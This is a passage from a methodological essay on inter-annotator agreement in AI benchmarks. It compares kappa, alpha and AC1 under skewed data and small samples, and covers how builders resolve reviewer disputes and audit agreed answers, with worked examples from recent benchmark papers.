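Landis and Koch (1977) proposed the best-known scale for kappa: slight (0.01 to 0.20), fair (0.21 to 0.40), moderate (0.41 to 0.60), substantial (0.61 to 0.80) and almost perfect (0.81 to 1.00). Krippendorff proposed stricter limits for alpha. He treated labels as reliable at 0.80 or above, as support for only tentative conclusions from 0.667 to 0.80, and as unreliable below that. A value of 0.65, which Landis and Koch call "substantial", is therefore unreliable by Krippendorff's limits. He later called 0.80 the absolute minimum and recommended 0.90.

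Klie and colleagues call these boundaries arbitrary and say they have no theoretical foundation. But in Artstein and Poesio's experience, such limits work reasonably well, and datasets that fall below them tend to be unreliable. This partly supports using a cut-off as a rule of thumb with the measure it was written for.

Using one measure's cut-off for another is harder to defend. In the hundred-question example, the same agreement of 0.90 is "moderate" by kappa (0.44), "substantial" by S (0.80) and "almost perfect" by AC1 (0.88). The difference is plainer in the table, which shows how often two reviewers have to match on yes/no questions to reach a cut-off of 0.80, if both say yes at the same rate.

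| Share of yes answers | Kappa, pi or alpha | S | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 90% | 0.964 | 0.900 | 0.836 |
| 99% | 0.996 | Always reached | Always reached |

In the last row, each reviewer says no to one question in a hundred, so they can disagree on at most 2% of the questions. Even if they never say no to the same question, S is 0.96 and AC1 is 0.98, while kappa is −0.01. A builder's promise of "agreement above 0.80" therefore means almost nothing unless the builder also states the measure and the proportion of yes and no answers.

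Klie and colleagues plotted the published values against these limits. Alpha was rarely above 0.80 and was usually below 0.667. By Krippendorff's standard, most of these labels are unreliable. But many of the tasks are ambiguous or subjective, and some of the low values may come from skew, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the data is bad. James notes that other researchers find fixed thresholds too rigid for such tasks and would rather judge agreement against a replication of the labeling.

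### Fifty questions are too few

If two reviewers match on 45 of 50 questions, their agreement is 0.90, but another 50 questions from the same benchmark could easily have given 0.84 or 0.94. The 95% confidence interval, using Wilson's formula for proportions, is about 0.79 to 0.96. The next table shows how the interval narrows with more questions when agreement stays at 90%. The last two columns give approximate intervals for kappa, first when the answers split evenly between yes and no, and then when 90% are yes.

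| Questions | Matches | Agreement | Kappa, even split (0.80) | Kappa, 90% yes (0.44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 0.79 to 0.96 | 0.57 to 0.91 | 0.04 to 0.85 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.83 to 0.94 | 0.65 to 0.89 | 0.16 to 0.73 |
| 200 | 180 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.70 to 0.87 | 0.24 to 0.65 |
| 500 | 450 | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.32 to 0.57 |

With a hundred skewed questions, the interval for kappa covers everything from "slight" to "substantial", so choosing one of those words would be pointless.

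Published agreement figures often come from small samples. Klie and colleagues examined 288 agreement results. (They write of 288 papers, but only 156 papers with human annotators reported agreement, so they presumably mean separate values.) For 197 of these results, several people had labeled the whole dataset. The other 91 came from a subset, with a median size of 200 items, and 26 of them used 100 items or fewer. None of the papers gave a confidence interval for its agreement value.

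Klie and colleagues recommend measuring agreement on at least 500 items, which should put a kappa or alpha of 0.80 within about 0.05 of the true value. The standard large-sample formula for kappa gives about 550 for yes/no questions whose answers split evenly. If 90% of the answers are yes, the same precision requires about 1,600 questions, so 500 is too few for a skewed benchmark.

A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. Klie and colleagues describe the case of TACRED, a dataset for classifying relations between things named in a text. Its builders inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% of the labels were wrong, with an interval of about 4% to 10%. A later team inspected every item and put the error rate at 23.9%. Sampling error can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so the two teams must have judged the labels differently or drawn on different kinds of items. Another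 team had estimated about 50%, from a smaller and biased sample.

### When the measures disagree

Several papers from 2026 report both a plain agreement rate and a corrected measure, and the two often support different conclusions. *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually clear example. It describes software that builds systems that look up passages before answering a question, then uses a language model to score the results. To test the scoring, Rehman, Lu and colleagues had two people make the same judgements independently, using a written protocol. One task was to decide whether the retrieved passages supported each statement in the reference answers (those stored as correct). The questions came from an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

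Rehman and colleagues published the agreement rates and the coefficients, and the counts in this table follow from them.

| Text | Statements | Both "supported" | Both "unsupported" | Disagreements | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 62 | 57 | 4 | 1 | 0.984 | 0.880 | 0.981 |
| Policy brief | 38 | 36 | 1 | 1 | 0.974 | 0.655 | 0.972 |
| *Alice* | 30 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0.967 | 0 | 0.966 |

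The two people disagreed exactly once on each text, yet kappa falls from 0.88 to 0 as the number of statements both found unsupported drops from four to one to none. Rehman and colleagues had asked only questions that the texts could answer, so nearly every statement had support, and they expected kappa and AC1 to diverge. The kappa of 0 for *Alice* is no reason to distrust the two people, but one "unsupported" verdict among 60 is too few to tell whether they would recognize an unsupported statement.

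Some low kappa values on skewed data are still worth taking seriously. For the policy brief, the same two people also checked 175 statements from the generated answers, as did the scoring software.

| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with person | 0.954 | 0.615 | 0.948 |
| Software with people (average) | 0.931 | −0.010 | 0.926 |

The software did nearly as well as a second person by agreement or AC1, but no better than chance by kappa. The figures for the two people fit only one set of counts, in which both marked the same seven statements as unsupported and one marked eight more. The statements that the software marked as unsupported were seldom ones that the people had marked. Rehman and colleagues describe the software's agreement as very strong, based on the plain rate and AC1, though they also report this weakness. Kappa is the more useful figure for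 anyone who wants the software to catch unsupported claims. The skew is much the same in both rows, so it can't explain the gap in kappa between 0.615 and −0.010.

Percent agreement and a corrected measure can also rank two tasks in opposite orders. Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Articles to Premises*, used language models to turn fact-checking articles into PrimeFacts, a collection of short statements of evidence. Some statements were rewritten from sentences that linked to a source, and a model found others by searching the whole article. Two people with a background in fact-checking independently labeled 100 statements of each sort. They rated how well each made sense on its own, from 1 (incomplete) to 3 (complete), and chose its type of evidence, such as a quote or a statistic.

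| Statements | Judgement | Agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten from linked sentences | Makes sense on its own | 0.87 | 0.255 |
| Rewritten from linked sentences | Type of evidence | 0.58 | 0.441 |
| Found in the whole article | Makes sense on its own | 0.835 | 0.474 |
| Found in the whole article | Type of evidence | 0.67 | 0.561 |

For the rewritten sentences, the two annotators agreed far more often on completeness than on evidence type, but alpha is lower for completeness. The agreement expected by chance can be calculated as (observed − alpha) / (1 − alpha). For evidence type, this gives (0.58 − 0.441) / (1 − 0.441) = 0.25, which is what four equally common labels would produce. The observed agreement of 0.58 is well above that, even though the annotators often disagreed, mostly about the label "context". For completeness, both usually chose 3, so they would have matched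 often even without reading closely.

The first and third rows are a fairer comparison, since they show the same people making the same judgement. Percent agreement is slightly higher for the rewritten sentences, but alpha is much higher for the statements from the whole article. Sahitaj and colleagues wanted to know whether the statements generally stand on their own, and both people thought most of them did. The alpha of 0.255 would matter more to someone using the ratings to remove incomplete statements, because the two people often flagged different ones.

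Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, report 95% agreement and a kappa of 0.66, and attribute the lower figure to skew. Their AI system writes peer reviews of scientific papers and logs the evidence behind each point. Two experts checked whether the log supported each review point and whether each log entry was faithful to the paper under review. Working backwards from the two reported figures gives an expected agreement of 0.85, which means that about 92% of the verdicts were positive. In the full audit, the experts accepted 118 of 120 review points and 150 of 172 log entries, which is also 92% overall, so skew does explain the kappa.

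The small sample is the larger problem. The audit covered 30 papers, but both experts labeled only six of them. With four review points per paper and the average number of log entries, those six papers yield roughly 58 verdicts. If the 95% agreement covers all of these, the experts disagreed on about three, and one more disagreement would have lowered kappa by about 0.1.

On a long rating scale, alpha can be very low even when two people give similar scores. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2026), two people rated model outputs for 50 German claims from 0 to 10. They were rating generated text, not checking an answer key. For the coherence of the models' justifications, alpha was −0.043, meaning that the two people's scores for the same claim were slightly further apart than scores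 paired at random. Gwet's AC2, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.822. Their scores differed by an average of only 0.46 points, and 92% were within one point of each other.

Hüsünbeyi and colleagues conclude that the scores covered too narrow a range for alpha to be high, and the differences between the two people's scores support this. The two were further apart on the correctness of the justifications than on their coherence, differing by 0.73 points on average, yet alpha was higher for correctness, at 0.419. The scores were close together even though the instructions asked for the full range from 0 to 10. The small differences in coherence scores are good evidence that both people saw the justifications as similarly coherent overall, but not that either could tell the more coherent justifications from the less coherent ones. The negative alpha suggests that the two didn't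 agree on which were which.

Each person rated the outputs of three models, and Hüsünbeyi and colleagues averaged each person's three ratings before calculating these agreement figures. Averaging can cancel out disagreements, so two people may agree less on a single output. Only one person rated the French outputs, so the paper has no agreement figure for that half of the evaluation.

### Answers and evidence in the same dataset

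Reviewers can agree closely on one judgement and much less on another about the same items. In EviScope, agreement on the status of the documents was 0.994. Deswal's two reviewers also noted whether the answer and the citation were valid, and agreement on those notes was only 0.744. If the notes covered the same 160 items, the reviewers disagreed on about 41 of them, compared with one for document status.

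Deswal sensibly left the notes out of the primary labels, since a label that two reviewers can't reproduce is a poor basis for scoring AI systems. But the 0.994 is not a check on the citations.

For FEVER, a dataset that Thorne and colleagues released in 2018, annotators labeled claims as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it or lacking enough information. They also picked out the sentences that justified a verdict of supported or refuted. Five people labeled each of 7,506 claims, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.68. For 1% of the data, a separate group searched Wikipedia for every usable sentence with no time limit. Measured against that search, the ordinary annotators' evidence had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.72, meaning that nearly all the sentences they chose were good but they missed more than a quarter of the usable ones.

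Agreement on evidence can be high, and it depends largely on how the form asks for it. In Rehman and colleagues' study, the two annotators didn't have to search for evidence because they saw five retrieved passages for each question and marked each one as useful or not. They gave the same verdict on 434 of 450 passages (0.964). Kappa was also high, between 0.89 and 0.93 for the three texts, because both verdicts were common. The annotators agreed on usefulness at least as well as they did on whether a statement had support.

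Counting by passage makes agreement look slightly higher than counting by question. If the 16 disagreements fell on 16 different questions, the two people chose identical sets of passages for only 74 of the 90 questions, or 0.82. If the disagreements fell on as few questions as possible, that number rises to 86. The published figures don't show where in this range the true number lies. Even 0.82 is high for exact agreement on sets, probably in large part because the two people chose from a short list of passages. FEVER's annotators had to find the relevant sentences themselves, and two people who search separately can stop at different places.

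### What the authors chose

The first decision behind any published agreement figure is whether to report one at all. Of the 298 papers with human annotators in Klie and colleagues' survey, 142 did not report agreement. Some of those teams probably never measured it, and others may have measured it and left it out. The survey records only what the papers mention, so it can't distinguish the two cases. If teams with low agreement are less likely to report it, published values are higher than typical ones by an unknown amount.

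The choice of measure can change which judgement looks most reliable. In another part of their study, Fang and colleagues had five experienced reviewers compare pairs of reviews on four qualities, and reported three measures of agreement for each. "Grounding" is how well a review ties its criticisms to specific parts of the paper, and "verifiability" is how well it justifies them.

| Quality | Krippendorff's alpha | Fleiss's kappa | Weighted Cohen's kappa (average of pairs) |
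|---|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Grounding | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Technical depth | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Verifiability | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.66 |

Verifiability has the lowest agreement of the four by Fleiss's kappa but the highest by weighted Cohen's kappa. Grounding is above Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.667 by alpha but would be only "moderate" by weighted kappa. Fang and colleagues deserve credit for reporting all three measures. The median paper in the survey used one, and its readers cannot tell whether the authors calculated others first.

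Authors also decide which items get a second reviewer. A random sample of the whole dataset gives a fair estimate of agreement, but a sample from a pilot round or one subject area may be easier or harder than the rest. In the survey, 29 papers filtered their data by agreement before release. If authors calculate agreement after discarding the disputed items, the figure will be high regardless of how the reviewing went.

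Even a fair agreement figure can be hard to connect to the released labels. For 46% of the labeling datasets, Klie and colleagues couldn't tell how the builders had combined several people's labels into one. A majority vote, an expert's ruling and a random choice would all leave the agreement figure unchanged but produce answer keys of different quality.

Readers can also seldom tell from the agreement figure what conditions the annotators worked under. James warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and can inflate agreement "for the wrong reasons", and that flat payment per item rewards speed. Two hurried reviewers who accept whatever looks plausible will agree more often than two careful reviewers who sometimes find different faults.

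Klie and colleagues recorded which quality checks each paper reported, but they didn't inspect the datasets to see how well the checks had worked. Their survey therefore can't show whether datasets with higher agreement contain fewer wrong labels. That would require a new inspection of the labels, ideally by people who had no part in the original review.

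## Case records of questions revised until reviewers agreed

When reviewers disagree about a benchmark question, the builders usually correct the key, reword the question, remove it, or have the reviewers settle on a label before release. Any of these removes the disagreement from the agreement rate, but the resulting test depends on which one they choose.

### Four ways to end a disagreement

Suppose a passage reads: "The bridge opened to walkers in May 1932. Cars first crossed it in March 1933." The question is "Was the bridge open in 1932?" and the answer key lists "no" as correct. Reviewer A answers yes, thinking of the walkers, while Reviewer B answers no, thinking of the cars.

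| What the builders do | Question after the change | Key | What a new reader faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the key | Was the bridge open in 1932? | Yes | The same ambiguity, with the other answer counted as right |
| Reword the question | Was the bridge open to cars in 1932? | No | A clear question that depends on the second sentence |
| Reword it and give the answer away | Was the bridge, which had no cars until 1933, open to cars in 1932? | No | A question that needs no passage |
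| Remove the question | (none) | (none) | Nothing |
| Settle on "no" | Was the bridge open in 1932? | No | The same ambiguity and the same key |

Correcting the answer key from no to yes gives a point to every system that answered yes and takes one from every system that answered no. The question's wording is as unclear as before, so the correction is an improvement only if yes is the better reading.

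Rewording changes what the question tests. To answer the version about cars, a reader has to infer from a date in 1933 that something had not yet happened in 1932. The builders could have asked instead whether the bridge was open to walkers, but that question nearly repeats the first sentence, and its answer is yes. The wording they choose therefore also affects the question's difficulty and the balance of yes and no answers.

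When a revised question gives away its answer, reviewers will agree on it every time, so the agreement rate can't expose the fault. Asking the question without the passage can expose it. The reviewers in *OKBench* guessed before they read the article, and *EgoSPARK* describes an automated version of this check. A language model answered each question three times without the video, and the builders dropped the questions it got right every time, which cut the set from 6,028 questions to 5,118. Random guessing would get a yes/no question right all three times with a probability of one in eight, so it is safer to compare the success rate over all the reworded questions with the rate expected from guessing.

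Removing disputed questions discards hard questions as well as bad ones. Removing all ten from the hundred-question example would leave 85 yes answers out of 90, raising the share of yes answers from 90% to 94%.

Reviewers can agree on a label without changing the test. If the reviewer who disputes the answer key gives way, the wording and the key stay the same and only the review record changes. If the reviewer who accepts the key gives way, the key changes too, and the result looks just like a correction. An outsider can check a correction against the passage, but reviewers may also settle because one of them is more senior or more stubborn.

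### What the builders changed

An and colleagues used three of these methods on AgentVidBench. They made 31 changes, mostly rewordings, but also seven corrected answer keys and one replacement of an old question with a new one. Blind review had flagged only 22 questions. Some of the other changes may have come from a further step, in which the team checked AI models' answers for problems the human reviewers had missed.

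The published kappa of 0.826 allows a rough estimate of how many questions were in dispute. With 26 options, chance agreement is only about 0.04, so any two of the three answers matched about 83% of the time. That implies about 25 disputed questions if each had one dissenter, or about 17 if all three answers always differed. An and colleagues do not report a second kappa for the revised questions.

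Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *SATA-BENCH*, relied more on removal. The benchmark's questions have several correct options and were adapted from existing datasets. Of 1,650 questions that had passed earlier filters, they report discarding 47 for ambiguity or disagreement and another 46 for quality problems. That should leave 1,557, but the released set has 1,604, which is 1,650 minus 46. The team may have removed the 47 before counting 1,650, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

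The paper's main text and appendix also describe the review differently. According to the main text, three annotators reviewed every question, and the team excluded any question on which the annotators did not reach consensus. According to the appendix, at least two annotators judged each question, and a third resolved disagreements or discarded the question. Under the appendix's procedure, a question can stay in the benchmark even if one reviewer rejected the answer key.

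The annotators also saw the original answer and four anonymous answers from AI models for each question, so their judgements were not blind. Xu and colleagues then scored models from the same four families on the benchmark. An annotator who was unsure could reasonably have leaned towards the options that most of the models chose, which would have moved the answer key towards the systems being tested.

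*UrduMMLU* removed every question on which two reviewers chose different answers, 1,611 in total. It also removed 1,247 that a reviewer had flagged, 243 that a reviewer was unsure about and five that had only one review. Agreement on the remaining questions is therefore 100% by construction.

In other projects, annotators correct their work until a reviewer accepts it. In *AISE-Bench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had annotators answer questions about academic papers and authors by querying databases. Reviewers gave reasons for each rejection, and the annotator then corrected the answer. The process reduced more than 6,000 candidates to 1,133, of which only 250 had two reviews. Zhang and colleagues also report an "inter-reviewer agreement" of 0.6608 on 356 samples, without naming the measure. Reviewers differed on about a third of the samples if this is percent agreement, but possibly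 on far fewer if it is kappa.

GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions from 2023, is an earlier and more careful example. After an expert wrote a question, another expert in the field answered it and suggested improvements. The writer then revised the question. A third expert, who had taken no part in the discussion, answered the new version to test the revised wording independently.

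Many AI developers use GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), its 198 questions are those that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Experts averaged 65% on the full set. Those experts' answers match the key on every Diamond question only because Rein and colleagues, who built GPQA, selected the questions that way, so new experts would probably do worse.

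### Reviewing someone else's review

Mishra and colleagues provide the clearest published contrast between separate reviews and verification. In the first three rows of the table below, reviewers worked separately but saw a label from the panel of language models. In the last two rows, the second reviewer could see the first review.

| Judgement | Records | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the document support an answer? (three reviewers) | 100 | 88.7% of pairs, 83% all three | 0.83 |
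| Type of conflict among documents | 943 | 83.5% | 0.77 |
| Reviewer's own confidence | 943 | 64.4% | 0.02 |
| Type of conflict, first review in view | 1,454 | 94.8% | 0.92 |
| Reviewer's own confidence, first review in view | 1,454 | 99.4% | 0.98 |

The two percentages in the first row describe the same reviews. All three reviewers agreed on 83 documents. On each of the other 17, two agreed and one differed, so one of the three possible pairs matched. The pairwise agreement rate is therefore (83 + 17/3) / 100 = 88.7%. This is the rate to compare with a figure from two reviewers, because adding a third reviewer makes unanimity less likely.

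When the second reviewer could see the first review, kappa was above 0.92 on all ten fields of the form. These records were different from the ones reviewed separately, but that can hardly explain the gap in the confidence field. Reviewers can't observe how sure someone else feels, and two people working separately matched on this field hardly more often than chance. With the first review visible, the two answers matched on 99.4% of records, probably because the second reviewers left the field unchanged.

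A proposed label can have a similar effect even when reviewers can't see each other's work. In the 943 training records, the first reviewer changed the panel's label 142 times and the second reviewer 48 times. They both changed it on only 19 records, and they chose the same replacement on 15 of those. So 772 of their 787 matches came from two people accepting the same proposal. If the proposals were mostly right, that is what good reviewers should do, but the agreement rate looks the same if reviewers accept proposals too readily. (The released training data keep the panel's labels throughout, even on those 15 records.)

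In *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes* (2026), two annotators reviewed 251 candidate queries with machine-suggested labels. One revised 156 and the other 149. Their labels matched on all 249 queries that both kept, for a kappa of 1.000. The paper notes that this "measures agreement on corrections, not independent labelling", a caveat that would be useful in any project that starts from suggested labels.

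*EgoSPARK* similarly states that its figures measure consistency in checking labels when reviewers can already see the question and its answer, rather than people's ability to do the task themselves. It adds that starting from shared labels probably raised agreement, while choosing unusually complicated questions probably lowered it.

Of 2,500 questions, reviewers passed 122 unchanged, edited the starting labels of 2,055 and rejected 323, mostly because the question or its answer was wrong. Most questions had only one reviewer, so the agreement figures come from the 62 questions that two more people also reviewed.

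Much of the 90.3% agreement on verdicts could have arisen by chance. Among the 1,639 released questions with human-verified evidence, the verdict was "edited" for 1,550, or 95%. Three reviewers who each said "edited" that often, without looking at the question, would all agree about 85% of the time. Two reviewers can also agree on "edited" after making quite different edits, which helps explain why their records of how events depend on each other overlapped so little.

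### Independence and negotiation

In *Intercoder agreement with Atlas.ti*, a guide to measuring agreement using a text-analysis program, Krippendorff sets out the requirements for a reliability test. The lead researcher writes the coding instructions without reference to the texts to be coded. Coders then apply the instructions independently to the same material. If a coder thinks of a new category, it counts only as a suggestion for improving the instructions before a later round.

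When coders work alone, their labels can match because of the text, the instructions, shared habits or luck. Once they talk, their labels can also match because one coder persuaded the other. The agreement rate doesn't distinguish persuasion from the other causes, so it no longer shows whether another pair of coders with the same instructions would reach the same labels.

Some qualitative researchers see no point in measuring reliability because they regard the researcher as the measuring instrument, with an understanding of the setting that an outsider can't replicate. Others think people can share an interpretation and work towards it as a team. The sociologist Kathy Charmaz, for instance, describes teams whose members code data separately, then compare and combine their results.

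This kind of negotiated coding makes sense for benchmark work. One reviewer may have noticed a date that the other missed, and a short discussion will fix the answer where a vote or a coin toss might not. Discussion can also produce an answer that neither reviewer had considered. In *Beyond the Keyword*, Ibrahim, Bessghaier and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,000 Arabic social media posts containing a word for anxiety into six categories, such as personal distress or political worry. Two annotators disagreed on 489 posts. In a later review, one author proposed a label for each post, another checked it, and they resolved their differences by consensus. The final label matched the first annotator's on 164 of the disputed posts, the second's on 245 and neither's on 80.

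Negotiation is therefore a reasonable way to choose an answer key, but it doesn't measure reliability. It also has a limit that matters more for benchmarks than for interview studies, because the systems under test get only the question and the passage. If the right answer depends on something the reviewers explained to each other, the builders need to add that explanation to the question. Otherwise, a system can lose the point for a sensible reading.

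Benchmark builders can settle reviewers' disagreements and still report independent agreement if they do the two separately. For *EHR-BENCH*, a Chinese benchmark of recruitment tasks, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had one expert review every record, a second look at difficult cases and a third rule on disagreements. They state that this is "not three independent annotations of every record". To measure agreement, they had two other people label 760 records independently before a senior reviewer settled the differences. Average kappa was 0.86 on the 474 records with fixed categories. Yang and colleagues also keep the reason and version history for each confirmed change, and they review affected records again when the criteria change. The record-level history isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how many labels changed or why.

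### Why the final 100% says nothing

If reviewers must answer disputed questions again until they agree, agreement will end at 100% however accurate they are. Two reviewers who answer 100 yes/no questions by tossing coins will agree on about 50. If they answer the disputed questions again, about 25 disputes will remain, then 12 or 13, and after seven rounds probably one or none. Once they agree on every question, about half the labels will be wrong. Two reviewers who are each right 95% of the time would also reach 100%, with far fewer rounds and far fewer errors. Agreement in the first independent round distinguishes the pairs, because it would be about 50% for the first and 90% for the second.

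Someone new has to repeat the labeling to show how reliable the final labels are, and Ibrahim and colleagues arranged such a test. In the first round, two annotators agreed on 51.1% of 1,000 posts (kappa 0.378). The authors then reviewed every post, including those on which the annotators had agreed, until all had a consensus label. Afterward, a new annotator labeled a random sample of 200 posts using the written guidelines, without seeing any earlier labels.

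| Posts in the sample | Number | New annotator matched the final label |
|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 60.5% |
| Recorded as verified consensus | 106 | 75.5% |
| Recorded as adjudicated | 94 | 43.6% |

The reviewers agreed on every final label by design, but a newcomer matched only 60.5% of them. On adjudicated posts, which had taken the reviewers the most work to decide, the newcomer matched fewer than half, so settling the label had not made these posts easy to classify. They were probably harder to begin with, so the low rate doesn't mean that adjudication made the labels worse. Ibrahim and colleagues rightly warn against reading the rise from 51.1% to 60.5% as an improvement, since the first figure compares two independent annotators and the second compares one annotator with a negotiated label. The single newcomer may also have been unusually good or bad at the task.

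*Canonical Procedural Actions* (Li, Li and Cheng, 2026) documents each round of developing a codebook for describing what AI agents do in customer-service conversations. The annotators were separate runs of a language model. In the first five rounds, each with 32 new conversations, disagreements and new suggestions could change the codebook. Before the sixth, Li and colleagues froze the codebook, instructions, scoring and a new batch of conversations. Two runs then annotated the batch without seeing each other's work, and their labels had an overlap of 0.982. The overlap fell to 0.798 when a match also required identical contextual evidence.

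Separating the rounds that shaped the codebook from the one that tested it is good practice, and benchmark builders could do the same with their questions. The overlap of 0.982 deserves less weight, because both runs used the same model and would tend to share its misreadings, and because 16 of the 26 test tasks had also appeared during development. Treating all the labels as one category raised the overlap only to 0.986, so labels accounted for very little of the remaining disagreement. Li and colleagues report all of this and describe the figure as a measure of repeatability, with no human check yet on whether the labels are right.

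*TripleGrader* (2026) describes software for grading short factual statements extracted from text. When someone revises a statement, the software drops the grades that no longer match it, and people grade the new version. Under the same rule, a revised benchmark question would have no agreement figure until reviewers had judged the revision. Deswal repaired the conflicting passages in EviScope before the blind review, so the agreement figure applies to the repaired version. Making repairs first takes no extra work and avoids much of the confusion about which version the figure describes.

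*RECON* (2026), a benchmark of memory in AI agents, shows how to handle disputes. Reviewers answered 200 questions without seeing the answer key. Their majority answer matched the key on 173, contradicted it on eight and was "unsure" on 19. For each of those last 27 questions, two people who hadn't worked on it before derived the answer again before looking at the key. This produces new evidence about the question, which a discussion doesn't. But they used the same packet of selected evidence as the first reviewers, so they couldn't have noticed anything it left out.

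*Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) recommends that the same experts label again after the instructions are revised, and suggests that two rounds are usually enough. This is a sensible way to find out whether the new instructions still confuse the people who complained about the old ones. But unlike new reviewers, who have only the instructions, those experts also remember the discussion, so higher agreement may come from that memory rather than from the revised instructions.

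If the builders then fix whatever the new reviewers dispute, the new figure also applies to a version that no longer exists. Revision has to stop at some point, and the most useful figure to publish is the one from the last blind round, with a count of any changes made after it. Another blind round needn't take much work. For AgentVidBench, two people from outside the project could answer the 31 changed questions blind, giving 62 answers, compared with 200 in the first round.

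## Audits of answers on which reviewers had agreed

When reviewers agree on an answer, benchmark builders usually accept it and spend their remaining time on the disputes. The number of wrong answers they accept depends largely on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes.

### How shared mistakes hide

Suppose two reviewers answer 2,000 yes/no questions, and the correct answer is yes for half of them. Each reviewer is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 82% of the questions, and only about 1% of the agreed answers are wrong. Now suppose that 100 of the questions contain a trap that makes both reviewers answer wrongly, and that they do as well as before on the other 1,900.

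| | Independent mistakes | Same 100 questions misread | Same 100 misread, fewer other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer's accuracy | 90% | 85.5% | 90% |
| Both right | 1,620 | 1,539 | 1,705 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 119 | 105 |
| Different answers | 360 | 342 | 190 |
| Exact-match agreement | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 7.2% | 5.8% |

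The trap slightly raises agreement and kappa, but it also raises the share of agreed answers that are wrong from about 1% to 7%. The reviewers in the last column are exactly as accurate as the independent pair and have higher agreement and kappa, but their agreed answers are nearly five times as likely to be wrong.

Adding reviewers doesn't help much if the same questions mislead all of them. If each reviewer has the accuracy in the middle column, 6.9% of the unanimous answers are wrong with three reviewers and 8.2% with five. The share rises because reviewers always agree on the same wrong answer to the misleading questions, while on the other questions, having more reviewers makes it more likely that one of them slips and disagrees with the rest.

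### Estimating each reviewer's accuracy

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates how accurate each reviewer is without an answer key. For yes/no questions, it estimates how often each reviewer says yes when the true answer is yes and how often they say yes when it is no. It first treats the majority answers as correct and estimates each reviewer's rates against them. It then uses those rates to calculate how probable each answer is, giving more weight to more accurate reviewers, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

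Weighting reviewers' answers by their accuracy can give a different result from a majority vote. Suppose a reviewer who is right 95% of the time says yes, and two who are right 75% of the time say no. If yes and no are equally common and the reviewers make errors independently, the odds of yes are 19 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 2.1 to 1. The probability of yes is therefore 0.68, although the majority said no.

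In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), Rebecca Passonneau and Bob Carpenter applied a probabilistic model to crowd workers' labels for word meanings. They argued that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels, and that a probability for each label is more informative than one coefficient for the whole dataset. In their survey, Klie and colleagues found only three datasets whose creators reported combining labels with such a model.

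Fitting these models to yes/no questions requires at least three reviewers. Two reviewers' answers provide only three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns, two for each reviewer and one for the share of true yes answers.

They also assume that reviewers make mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed. The three reviewers who share a trap violate this assumption, but their answers don't show it. Their real accuracy is 85.5%, yet three independent reviewers with an accuracy of 90.6% would produce exactly the same mix of answers. The model therefore estimates that about 0.1% of the unanimous answers are wrong, when 6.9% are. With more reviewers, an analyst might notice more unanimous answers than the model predicts, but easy questions would have the same effect, so someone would have to check the answers to tell easy questions from traps.

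### Rechecking agreed and disputed answers

In their consensus review, Ibrahim and colleagues rechecked all 511 Arabic posts that their two annotators had labeled the same way. Two authors did the review, using the existing guidelines without revising them, and changed 120 of the agreed labels (23.5%).

Most of the changes came from the part of the guidelines on the leftover category, "not interpretable". Both annotators had put 189 posts in that category, and the authors moved 96 of them elsewhere. The rules for the category mentioned news reports, but under the guidelines' rule for news reports, 57 of the 96 posts belonged in a separate category for political worry. Outside the leftover category, the authors changed 24 of 322 agreed labels, or 7.5%.

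One annotator matched the final labels on 555 of the 1,000 posts and the other on 636. They chose the same wrong label on 120 posts. If they had made their mistakes independently and spread them evenly over the other five categories, they would have done so on about 32.

But the changed labels weren't necessarily corrections. The two authors had seen the annotators' labels and reviewed the posts together, and the newcomer who later labeled a sample of the posts often disagreed with the authors. The 23.5% therefore measures how often the authors overruled two annotators who had agreed, and the true error rate could be higher or lower.

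*RECON*, by contrast, rechecked only the questions on which reviewers hadn't confirmed the key. In the blind review of 200 questions, the majority answer from three engineering students matched the key on 173. Adjudicators attributed 20 of the 27 mismatches to the students and seven to ambiguous questions, and found no wrong keys.

From this result, *RECON* calculates that at most 1.9% of its keys are wrong, with 95% confidence. That bound counts the 173 matches as correct, although nobody rechecked them. The assumption is fairly safe here, because a program worked out each answer before a language model wrote the case file. It would be much less safe for a benchmark whose key came from people like the reviewers. The seven ambiguous questions are a bigger concern. The builders reworded them, but if the same share of the 1,404 questions outside the sample is ambiguous, about 50 more remain.

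*RECON* has a computed key against which the students' majority answers can be checked. The majority gave a definite answer to 181 questions and contradicted the key on eight, and the adjudicators attributed six of those contradictions to student error. A benchmark builder who had used the majority answers as the key would have released at least six wrong answers, about 3% of the 181.

### Humanity's Last Exam

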